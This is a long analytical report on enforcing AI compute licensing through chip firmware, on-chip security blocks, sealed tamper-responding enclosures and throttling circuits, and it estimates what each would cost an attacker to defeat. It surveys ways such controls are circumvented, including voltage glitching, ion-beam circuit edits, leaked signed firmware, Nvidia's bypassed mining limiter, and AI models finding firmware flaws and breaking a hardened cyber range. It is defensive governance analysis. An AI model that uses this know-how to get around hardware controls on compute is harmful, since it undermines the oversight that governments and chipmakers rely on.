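Rollback protection stops a chip from loading firmware older than a minimum version, which can be raised but never lowered. If a manufacturer introduces licensing in version 20 and a chip's minimum is still 15, its owner can avoid licensing by loading any version from 15 to 19. Petrie therefore proposes that owners raise the minimum when they install the update and prove by attestation that they have done so.

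Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in versions 20 to 22, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 23. A chip whose minimum version is 20 can still load the flawed versions. The issuer can refuse further licences until the owner raises the minimum to 23, but an owner who knows how to exploit the flaw no longer needs licences. Like revoking a stolen key, the fix can't recover chips that attackers already control.

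Raising the minimum firmware version too often has two practical drawbacks. If an update were faulty, the owner couldn't go back to the previous version. On chips that count versions with fuses, each increase would also use up a bit that could have recorded a licence. With 100 spare bits and an increase every three months for five years, 80 bits would be left for licences. To cover the five years, each licence would have to last about 23 days instead of 18.

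Old signed software can remain a problem long after its release, as it has on PCs. In 2026 the security company ESET reported 11 old "shims", small start-up programs that Microsoft had signed so that Linux could run on PCs with Secure Boot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Eleven Vulnerable UEFI Shims Enable Secure Boot Bypass* explains that an attacker could copy one of them to a modern PC and use it to start unsigned software. Newer shims use a version-based revocation system, but the old ones never check it. ESET reported the problem in February, and Microsoft revoked the 11 programs in June, according to The Hacker News' *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot* (2026). Nobody knows how many other old shims PCs still accept, because the public catalogue of them begins in 2017.

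### Chips already sold

A firmware update adds licensing only to chips whose owners install it. The manufacturer can load the licensing firmware onto new chips and raise their minimum firmware version before shipping. Owners of existing chips have little reason to accept an update that lets someone else switch their chips off.

Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible. Elsewhere, governments could make it a condition of favourable treatment in future export applications, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives might work on large cloud companies, which expect to buy more chips and want support for the ones they have. They would do little to persuade smugglers, who have no warranty and don't apply for export licences.

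Chips from before licensing would matter less over time. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, they would supply at most an eighth of it after three years. But Nvidia has already sold millions of H100-generation chips, and Petrie's threshold for concern is only 10,000. For several years, a secret project might find it easier to buy old chips than to break the licensing on new ones.

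Older chips without licence enforcement would probably sell for more. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining only on new graphics cards, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported. Lal (2022), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3000 series LHR mining limit gets fully bypassed*, notes that older cards without the limit often sold at a premium.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

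The mining limit is the nearest precedent for firmware licensing on Nvidia's processors. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that software for the new RTX 3060 would detect the mining of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and cut the mining speed by about half. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, a company spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the chip, its firmware and the driver, the program through which a computer controls the card, would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

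Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia itself released a developer driver containing internal code that switched off the card's mining limiter in some configurations. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Every earlier driver for the card had included the limit, so miners had no older version to go back to. Nvidia withdrew the developer driver, but miners who had copies could keep using them indefinitely. The release did less damage than it could have because the driver was for Windows, while most industrial miners preferred Linux.

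Nvidia later reinstated the limit, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. TechPowerUp reported that this involved new cards with a different device ID, so that software could tell them apart from older cards. The faulty driver would still work on cards already sold.

Outsiders eventually defeated the improved versions too. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reports that NiceHash, a mining company, released a partial bypass and then a full one for all but two of the limited models. Those two had a third version of the limiter, which NiceHash mostly defeated later the same month, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

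| Date | Event | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia introduces the limit on the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's own driver removes it | 100% in some configurations |
| August 2021 | NiceHash partly bypasses an improved version | 70% |
| Early May 2022 | NiceHash bypasses it on most models | 100% |
| May 19, 2022 | NiceHash bypasses the third version | 90% |

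The later bypasses are weaker evidence against compute licensing than the driver released by mistake. The limiter had to recognise mining, and miners could disguise their programs to fool it, as HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* points out. A licence check would apply to all work, so disguising the work wouldn't help. NiceHash's final bypass ran with ordinary Nvidia drivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, so miners apparently didn't need to break the firmware signature.

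The mistaken driver is more worrying because a manufacturer could make the same mistake with licensing firmware. Engineers need test firmware that runs without licences, and releasing a single copy signed with the normal key would be enough to unlock any chip that accepted its version number. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by signing test versions with a separate key that only development chips accept.

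Miners also had less to gain than AI developers would. Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day, so removing the limit was worth roughly $2.50 a day. A $30,000 AI chip that lasts five years costs its owner about $16 a day and produces nothing without a licence.

### Attacks on the start-up check

Someone who can defeat secure boot doesn't need a signed release. In April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. The chip's start-up program could accept data over a USB cable before it checked any signatures, and it didn't properly limit the amount. Someone with physical access to the console could use this to run their own software. Nintendo had already sold more than 17 million consoles, and no update could repair them because the start-up program was in permanent memory. New consoles had a corrected chip.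 The Switch also used fuses to block old firmware, but the attacker's software ran before that check.

A comparable flaw in an AI chip would defeat firmware licensing on every unit already made. The start-up program is much smaller than the rest of the firmware, so manufacturers can examine it more thoroughly, but they have to get it right before production.

Even a correct start-up program can fail if an attacker disrupts the processor running it. In 2021 researchers at the Technical University of Berlin attacked the secure processor that starts AMD's server chips. They briefly lowered its voltage at the right moment, causing an error that made the processor accept firmware they had supplied. The attack used inexpensive equipment and worked on three generations of chips. The researchers also extracted secrets from which they could derive attestation keys.

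In 2023, members of the same group and an independent researcher used this method on the AMD processor in Tesla's entertainment system. This let them turn on paid features, such as heated rear seats, for free. They also extracted the key the car uses to identify itself to Tesla. A software update couldn't fix the underlying weakness.

The Tesla case closely resembles compute licensing because the attackers were owners unlocking hardware they already had. But they had to open each computer and connect equipment to its circuit board. Someone with 10,000 AI chips would have to do this 10,000 times, and might have to repeat the voltage attack at every restart. Nvidia's AI chips may also resist voltage attacks better than AMD's did, but there appear to be no public tests of how well they would withstand a determined owner.

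### AI and the search for firmware flaws

Developers write most firmware in C, a language in which it is easy to accidentally write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to run their own code inside the firmware, where they could change the meter or skip the halt. These errors also occur in code written for security. A February 2026 entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) describes one in the start-up software of AMD's secure processor.

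The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) argues in an April essay that an attack using a single flaw in the firmware would need few resources because it would work on every chip. Rohlf expects states to extract the firmware, study it and try to steal its source code. Fixing a flaw would be unusually difficult because the chips would be in the hands of the people exploiting it. Rohlf concludes that any such scheme would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

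Finding these flaws takes much less work with AI. In early 2025 Microsoft used an AI assistant to help find 20 flaws in three open-source start-up programs. SC Media's *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot* reports that when the team asked the assistant for the five most pressing problems in one program, three were false alarms, one was not exploitable and one was serious. The researchers estimated that the assistant saved them about a week.

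By October 2026, AI could find flaws that years of testing had missed. Researchers at Google and Anthropic, each using AI models, independently discovered a critical error, at least 16 years old, in EDK II, the open-source code on which most server start-up firmware is based. Google's team used the error to start an unsigned operating system despite Secure Boot, according to IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI*. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* reports that several projects had run automated tests on similar code after an earlier set of flaws and had not found it.

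This flaw is in the firmware of servers, not AI chips, and an attacker needs some control of the local network. An expert quoted by TecnoAndroid says that the attack must be adapted to each model and firmware version. That would be less of an obstacle for someone with 10,000 identical chips, who would have to adapt it only once.

The researchers had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, but a firmware supplier published a fix early. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warns that attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit servers without it, and that most servers could take months to receive it. An owner who wanted to evade compute licensing could likewise decline each update and study it to find flaws in the version they had kept.

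The security company Forescout measured the cost of this kind of search in software that connects industrial and medical devices to networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that Forescout's AI system and researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, in about 90 hours, which the company compared with nine months of manual analysis in an earlier project. The AI models cost at most $2,300, or about $23 per confirmed flaw, excluding staff time and the work of building the system. An attacker may have only the compiled version of an AI chip's firmware, which is harder to read than source code. Automated inspection of compiled programs cost Forescout about six times as much, which would still be trivial for a billion-dollar project.

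The system found only 33 of 82 flaws that the researchers already knew about, and it was worse at finding errors of logic than errors in memory use. Turning a flaw into a reliable attack also takes further work.

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 results suggest that AI can increasingly carry out the later steps too. The institute tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models tested hypotheses and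 built their own tools, using knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals.

Zero Energy did not test chip firmware, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The institute also turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to respond. Those last two conditions matter less for compute licensing. An owner attacking a chip in their own laboratory faces no security staff. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects openly available models to reach similar abilities during 2027, and attackers could run those models without the developer's safeguards.

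Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving current software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found a new flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by studying the device's compiled software. However, it solved none of the hardest challenges and did not break any fully hardened target. Firmware hardened to that standard might therefore have withstood this model, although GPT-6.2 Astra has since followed it.

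### What defenders can do with the same tools

A manufacturer can run the same searches before release, and it has the source code. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports a cost of about $152 per fix. Petrie had named the contest as a model for a programme to find flaws in licensing firmware.

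The defender has to be very thorough, however. Suppose a release contains ten exploitable flaws. The manufacturer has a 40% chance of finding each one, roughly Forescout's rate on known flaws, and an attacker who searches later has the same chance. If the searches are independent, the attacker has a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw that the manufacturer missed. If the manufacturer instead finds each flaw with 95% probability and the attacker's rate stays at 40%, that chance falls to 18%.

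Two searches with the same tool would tend to find the same flaws, so the manufacturer benefits from searching first. But an attacker can wait for a better tool. A chip sold in 2028 might still be running in 2033, and its owner could search the 2028 firmware with 2033 AI models. The manufacturer could use those models too, but it could only fix the flaws through updates, which the owner might refuse.

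A machine-checked proof would hold up better against future tools. Programmers write a precise statement of what the code must do, such as never starting work without a valid licence. They then write a proof that the code always does this, and another program checks every step. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of C. The project took around 20 person-years. Amazon has since used automated checking to prove that some of its data centres' start-up code is free of memory errors, and Nvidia has written some security firmware in SPARK, a language designed for such proofs.

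A licence check is small enough that verifying it is realistic, and AI should reduce the labour. But the rest of an AI chip's firmware is much larger, and if all of it could write to the meter, a flaw anywhere could defeat even a perfectly verified licence check. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to run the check on a separate small processor or prove that the other code can't interfere with it.

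A proof also assumes that the processor carries out instructions correctly, and a voltage attack breaks that assumption. It covers only the firmware release it was written for, so an owner whose chip still accepts an older release can load that one instead.

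## Enforcing licences in the chip's circuitry

Designers could avoid firmware's weaknesses by building the licence check into the chip's circuits. Published proposals would use thousands of small checking circuits, one supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, or new limits on the activity counters that AI chips already have.

### Thousands of security blocks

In Petrie's 2025 design, each security block works independently of the others:

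1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the piece of logic it controls does not work.
2. The owner obtains a licence for the block's current nonce. The block checks it and adds to its allowance.
3. Each time the logic performs an operation, the block subtracts one.
4. At zero, the logic stops until another licence arrives.

An ordinary processor elsewhere on the chip can collect the nonces and deliver the licences. It needs little protection, because an owner who tampers with it still can't produce a valid signature.

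The controlled logic can be very simple, provided the chip needs it. Petrie suggests an adder, or a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the logic operates two billion times a second, a half-day allowance is 86 trillion operations, which requires a 47-bit counter.

The signature checker takes up about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors in each block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

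Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against glitches and side channels, which reveal secrets through power use or timing. Even without that protection, the budget is tight, since storing the nonce and the allowance would take about 3,500 of the 4,000 transistors that the signature checker leaves free. But this is not a serious obstacle, because the main type of block holds no secret that a side channel could reveal, and even blocks three times as large would occupy only 1.5% of the chip.

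### Why the attacker must defeat so many blocks

Attackers usually have the advantage in computer security because they need to find only one weakness. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this. Disabling one block frees only one small piece of logic, so the attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

The table shows how quickly small failure rates add up, assuming each attempt to remove a block either works or ruins the logic that the block controls.

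| Success rate per block | Whole chip, 1,000 blocks | Whole chip, 10,000 blocks | One core, 70 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 23,000 | Practically zero | 49% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | 93% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% | 99% |

The last column shows a weakness in the argument. Petrie assumes that damage to any part of an AI chip makes the overall computation faulty, but these chips have many similar cores and can run with some switched off. The H100 design has 144 cores, and Nvidia sells it with 132 or fewer enabled, partly because some cores have manufacturing defects. If designers spread 10,000 blocks evenly over the cores, each core would have about 70. An attacker with a 99% success rate on each block could then free about half the cores and switch off the rest.

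Designers can prevent this by putting many of the blocks in parts that every core depends on, such as the memory controllers and the main data switches. With 1,000 blocks there, the same attacker would ruin all but one in every 23,000 chips.

### Editing the circuits with an ion beam

Chip companies use focused ion beams to test a correction on a finished chip before paying for new masks. Electronic Design's *FIB Circuit Edit Becomes Increasingly Valuable in Advanced Node Design* compares the work to microsurgery. The beam of gallium ions mills through conductors and, with suitable gases, can also deposit new ones.

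Petrie argues that most gallium tools cannot resolve the features of AI chips, which are made on processes below 7 nanometres, but this looks doubtful. EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020) acknowledges that many experts think editing is no longer feasible below 20 nanometres, but reports that the company has edited customers' chips at single-digit sizes. EAG sells this service, so it has an incentive to overstate its abilities, but it describes producing hundreds of edited samples for demonstrations and testing. The process names also exaggerate the difficulty. On a "5-nanometre" chip, even the most closely packed wires are around 30 nanometres apart, and the wires in the upper layers are much wider.

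The number of edits an attacker must make protects a chip better than the size of those edits. If each of EAG's 300 samples needed three edits, the total would be 900, fewer than an attacker would need for one chip with a thousand blocks. At an hour per edit, that chip would take six weeks of continuous work, and one with 10,000 blocks would take more than a year. The attacker would also have to find the blocks and work out their wiring first, whereas EAG's customers can supply the design files.

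Petrie would make each edit harder by placing the security transistors right next to the logic they control, so that a slightly misplaced cut would damage the chip. Each block could also have several allowance counters, so that the attacker would have to alter all of them.

Newer manufacturing processes also make chips harder to edit. Engineers often reach the transistors from the back of a chip by thinning the silicon, but the newest processes put the power wiring there. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Intel has such a process in production, and Samsung and TSMC plan to follow. Thinning these chips would destroy their power connections, according to Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, which promotes a tool for opening a small window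 instead. Chipmakers need to debug their own products, so toolmakers have a strong commercial reason to keep editing possible.

### Glitches and shared test circuits

A voltage glitch can disturb all the blocks at once if they share a power supply. Petrie replies that glitches are unreliable and that an attacker would have to succeed against thousands of separate circuits. However, the attacker need not succeed against them all at once, because a block that wrongly accepts a licence keeps its allowance while the attacker tries again on the others. If each attempt unlocked 1% of the blocks that were still locked, only one in a thousand would remain locked after 690 attempts, which would take less than 12 minutes at one attempt a second.

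Petrie suggests adding glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance. If each glitch attempt also triggered the detectors in half of the unlocked blocks, only about 2% of the blocks would be unlocked at any time. The detectors are therefore essential to the design, although Petrie presents them as optional. Running the blocks' checks at random times would also help, because a single glitch would then hit fewer blocks at a vulnerable moment.

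The blocks might also share test circuitry. Factories test chips through scan chains, which link the chip's storage cells so that test equipment can read and set them. If the chains included the allowances, someone who gained access to the chains could fill every allowance without a licence. Designers could burn a fuse to disconnect the chains after testing, but an attacker might need only one circuit edit to reconnect them. Leaving the allowances out of the chains and testing them another way would be safer.

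### Programs that avoid the blocks

An attacker might not need to disable the blocks if a program could do useful work on parts of the chip that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every route for computation or data passes through several blocks. Design software could automate much of this audit by deleting the controlled logic from the circuit diagram and looking for any route that still connects the memory to the arithmetic units.

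The audit would also have to consider how the logic behaves once it stops. If a stopped switch sent every packet left instead of blocking them all, a program could keep its data on the left and continue working.

AI programs also tolerate small errors, and developers already train models with numbers rounded to 8 bits. A block that controlled only the last digit of a sum would barely affect the result if it stopped. The blocks should control something whose failure ruins the result, such as memory addresses or the leading digits of a number.

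### A flaw that all the blocks share

Thousands of blocks don't protect against a mistake in their shared design. If every block had the Java bug described earlier, all 10,000 would accept an all-zero signature, so an attacker wouldn't need an ion beam to bypass them.

Petrie suggests making several physical layouts of the main design, as well as mixing signature methods on each chip. An attacker would have to map each layout before editing it, but all the layouts would contain the same logical errors because they come from the same source code.

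Giving the licence blocks different designs helps more. If each of three designs had a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, and the attacker had to defeat all three, the chance of success would be one in 8,000. But this assumes designers make mistakes independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent mistakes would explain. Licence blocks with different signature methods would probably share fewer errors, but they would still follow the same rules for adding to an allowance and using it up.

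Variety also increases the risk to honest owners, who need every design to work. If each of the three designs had a 5% chance of a fault that stopped licensed chips, the chance of at least one such fault would be 14%, and no update could repair it. Petrie acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, but expects chipmakers' existing test methods to keep the risk low. The blocks are also small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the logic follows the specification, though the specification itself could be wrong.

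### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The flexHEG proposal concentrates the protection in one place. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set the goal that even highly sophisticated tampering should not get past the check without permanently ruining the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines how engineers might build such a device. A guarantee processor would supervise the AI chip, and an enclosure would protect both.

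In the strongest version, all data and instructions would have to pass through an "interlock", which the guarantee processor controls. The processor would check the owner's licence and use a secure clock or cycle counter to measure how long the chip had run since the last licence. When the licensed time ran out, the processor would block further use of the chip.

Each licence could also specify the oldest acceptable version of the processor's own software. An owner who refused an update could then not use new licences. This is an advantage over security blocks, whose rules nobody can change after manufacture.

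The processor's location determines how much data it must handle. The table gives Petrie and Aarne's figures for an H100 and their estimates of the computing power needed to encrypt the traffic so that nobody can read or alter it in transit.

| Connection the processor controls | Data rate | Cost of encryption, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its main memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
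| Chip to nearby chips (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Chip towards the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the burden on the chip. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which other companies can replace without redesigning the AI chip. This placement would seriously weaken licence enforcement in Nvidia's NVL72 system, where the 72 chips in a rack communicate over NVLink without using the network cards. If the licences expired, the cards could cut the rack off from other racks, but the 72 chips could go on working together. To stop them, the guarantee processor would need to control the chips themselves or the routes by which they receive work.

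### Detecting and responding to an intrusion

A fine conductor could run back and forth through the enclosure's walls, with sensors monitoring its resistance or capacitance. Other sensors could detect laser light, radiation, unusual temperatures and voltage glitches. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting many sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker couldn't prevent the response by disabling one sensor. A battery would keep the sensors running while the chip was unplugged.

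Evidence of tampering is not enough once a government has expelled the inspectors, so the enclosure must stop the chip from working if someone tampers with it. Erasing the chip's keys might not do this, even if the chip needed them to decrypt its firmware or calibration settings. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak a decrypted copy of the firmware or settings, which attackers could use to unlock all their chips.

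They therefore describe three ways to destroy the chip:

- Capacitors could discharge into it at a voltage high enough to damage its circuits. Engineers could add them to existing designs.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses could change state permanently. The manufacturer would have to design the chip so that it worked only with the antifuses in their original state.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns at very high temperature, could melt important parts. This is the most experimental option.

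Destroying the chip punishes a failed attempt, but a large project can tolerate losing some chips. Someone with 10,000 stolen chips could ruin 100 while learning to open the enclosure and still have 99% of them.

Some evidence suggests that good enclosures are hard to defeat. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest FIPS 140 security rating in April 2025 and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers at Cambridge extracted a key from an older IBM device in 2001, but they exploited its software and left the enclosure intact. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

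The guarantee processor could also have a software flaw, which would unlock the whole chip because each chip has only one such processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority's decision. They note that adding manufacturers may also make it easier for one of them to sabotage the chip.

### Cooling, repairs and false alarms

Existing tamper-responding devices produce far less heat than an AI chip such as Nvidia's B200, which gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure wall ran between the B200 and its cooler, a wall that added even a hundredth of a degree per watt would make the chip 12 degrees hotter at full power.

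The enclosure could instead include the cooler, but air or liquid would then have to pass through the enclosure's wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air openings with a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio signals to check that nobody has disturbed the foam. In liquid-cooled systems, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass heat to a second loop outside.

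Repairs are a bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of these stops to hardware faults. That is roughly one fault a year for every seven chips. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about ten faults a year. Technicians could clear some of them remotely, but others would require opening the enclosure, which the seal has to prevent.

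Smaller enclosures would lose fewer working chips when one failed, but would need closer integration with each chip. Petrie and Aarne also consider sealing spare chips inside, which would be easier in systems like the NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches. In Google's systems, data passes from chip to chip across a grid, so a failed chip is harder to route around.

False alarms would be expensive if the response destroyed the chip. Suppose each enclosure had ten sensors and each sensor had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. If any one sensor could trigger destruction, a fleet of a million chips would lose about 10,000 a year, worth $300 million at $30,000 each. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent nearly all of those losses, but it would give an attacker more opportunity to deceive the sensors. A temporary shutdown pending inspection would be much cheaper,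 though it would not help once a government had stopped admitting inspectors.

### Adapting the existing counters

RAND's proposal needs the least new hardware. As Ansari describes it, the manufacturer would add logic that compares the chip's existing activity counts with maximum values in a licence.

The fallback to 1% of normal performance would be less disruptive than a halt, and owners could presumably still test a machine while waiting for a new licence. It would also keep a small stolen batch from being useful, since 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. But a state with a million unlicensed chips would still have the equivalent of 10,000 at full speed, which is the number Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorised users from having.

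A greater weakness is that an attacker who controlled the firmware might be able to reset the count. The manufacturer could add a separate counter that only the licence circuit could change, but this would require a new chip, which would remove much of the scheme's speed advantage. If the chip had only one licence circuit, a few edits might disable it.

Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. This seems reasonable because a company that could lose its licence has more reason not to tamper with its counters. Security blocks have an advantage for licensing that must survive an open breach of a treaty, because an attacker can't defeat them by breaking into one place. Designers could also combine the approaches, and Petrie lists enclosures among the possible defences for security blocks.

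### Slowing a chip by degrees

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes circuits that slow AI work by restricting a chip's memory. Ma and Forzani designed them to limit an AI model that might be behaving dangerously, but a licence circuit could use the same controls. They tested the effects in a simulator of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and did not build any hardware.

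The table shows how much performance fell when the simulator cut a resource to one-eighth or made a delay eight times longer. "Prefill" is the stage in which a language model processes a prompt, and "decode" is when it generates the answer.

| Restriction | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching the shared cache | 3% | 80% |
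| Lower data rate from the shared cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to each core's memory | 63% | 17% |
| Slower clock for the connections across the chip | 87% | 59% |

Each of the four memory restrictions would need about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells or fewer, a negligible number on an AI chip. They would also take effect quickly, as the slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle. Ma and Forzani convert this to 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is about 57 microseconds.

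Ma and Forzani prefer the memory restrictions to a slower clock because they leave other work on the chip less affected. A licensing scheme should limit that other work too, so that an unlicensed owner can't escape the limit by changing the program. A slower clock might therefore suit licensing better. None of the restrictions comes close to RAND's 99% reduction, and combining them may not be enough, because most pairs slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest.

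The study shows that fine control over performance adds little overhead. Because it assumes that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, it is not evidence that the controls would withstand an owner who modifies the circuitry with an ion beam.

### A compromised design or factory

Editing chips one at a time is slow even for a state. Ansari therefore considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from governments, because a single change to the design or the masks would affect every chip in a production run. Such a change might make all the blocks accept a secret licence or let a hostile government shut down a rival's chips.

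Ordinary testing would probably miss such a change. A factory can easily confirm that each chip stops without a licence, but if the hidden trigger were a secret 128-bit number, testers would have almost no chance of guessing it.

Petrie would therefore audit the final design as well as imaging a sample of the chips. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes removing the layers of an entire chip with an ion beam so that microscopes can record the structures underneath. This supports Petrie's proposal, though AI chips now have smaller features and far more transistors. If the imaging software misread one transistor in a billion, it would report 80 false discrepancies on an H100, and investigators would have to check each one.

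Imaging can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved design. Modern chips include many components from outside suppliers, and one altered file could change every security block made from it. Keeping the blocks small and publishing their design would make them easier to audit. Auditors would still have to check the rest of the chip for circuits that could bypass the blocks.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor could be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with circuits that engineers configure after it is made. Its regular structure may make tampering easier to see. If engineers varied the configuration, factory staff also wouldn't know which part of the chip would check the licence. However, if the processor is added after the AI chips are made, someone could divert them before it is added. Building the processor into the AI chip would avoid this risk.

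### Readiness and lead times

Ansari's 2026 review rates hardware off-switches, on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", one step above "speculative", the lowest of four ratings. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment.

No public prototype of a licensed AI chip had appeared by December 2026. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use, which could help verify how an owner uses a chip but doesn't enforce a licence. The nearest recent experiment may be *WADJET* (2026), which concerns authorising whole computing jobs on FPGA-based accelerators. Authorising a job resembles checking a licence, but an FPGA's circuits come from a configuration file, so such a system can't show how well fixed circuits in an AI chip would resist physical attack.

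Researchers could begin testing without waiting for Nvidia. They could put a few hundred security blocks on a small chip, made with an older and cheaper process, and invite laboratories to attack it. This would test the signature checks, the glitch detectors and the claim that many blocks are harder to defeat than one. It would reveal less about ion-beam editing, because the chip's features would be larger than those on an AI chip.

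Getting the circuits into AI chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or longer if the growth in computing power slowed. If manufacturers began now, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between August 2030 and late 2034. Ansari also cites CNAS's estimate that sufficiently wide deployment would take a further four years. Adding CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development gives a finish date between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

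Adding guarantee processors to existing chips could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a programme costing $10 million to $100 million might achieve deployment in two to four years if the parts proved easy to integrate. They had wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Many of those data centres will now probably open without it.

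The delay also affects who could impose licensing. At present a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a small group of governments could require the new circuits. Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the circuits are ready. If China could make competitive chips by the early 2030s, it would have to agree to put the circuits in its own chips.

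## What each kind of enforcement costs to defeat

Building licence checks into circuitry would take years longer than adding them to firmware. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much more an attacker would have to spend to defeat the circuitry. A simple model separates two kinds of spending:

total cost = one-off cost + (cost per chip × number of chips)

The one-off cost covers finding a method that works, including the laboratory and staff, while the cost per chip is for using that method on each further chip. Petrie and Aarne say that scaling up physical attacks depends on the success rate, the availability of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes.

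### Assumptions

Physical attacks ruin some chips, so the model includes a price of $120,000 per chip. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts an American server with eight of Nvidia's leading B300 chips at $770,000 to $1.2 million, or $96,000 to $150,000 per chip, including a share of the server. In April the price per chip was about $69,000, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026).

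*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) puts the tools for reading secrets out of a chip with a laser at $100,000 to $1 million. Laboratory equipment is probably a small part of the one-off costs, and most of the money would go on skilled people and failed experiments. The other inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has publicly attacked a licensed AI chip.

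| Attack | One-off cost | Labour and equipment per attempt | Chips ruined | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a firmware flaw | $10 million | $10 | None | $10 |
| Fault injection during secure boot | $5 million | $500 | 2% | $3,000 |
| Stealing the licence-signing key | $300 million | $10 | None | $10 |
| Opening a sealed enclosure | $50 million | $8,000 | 20% | $40,000 |
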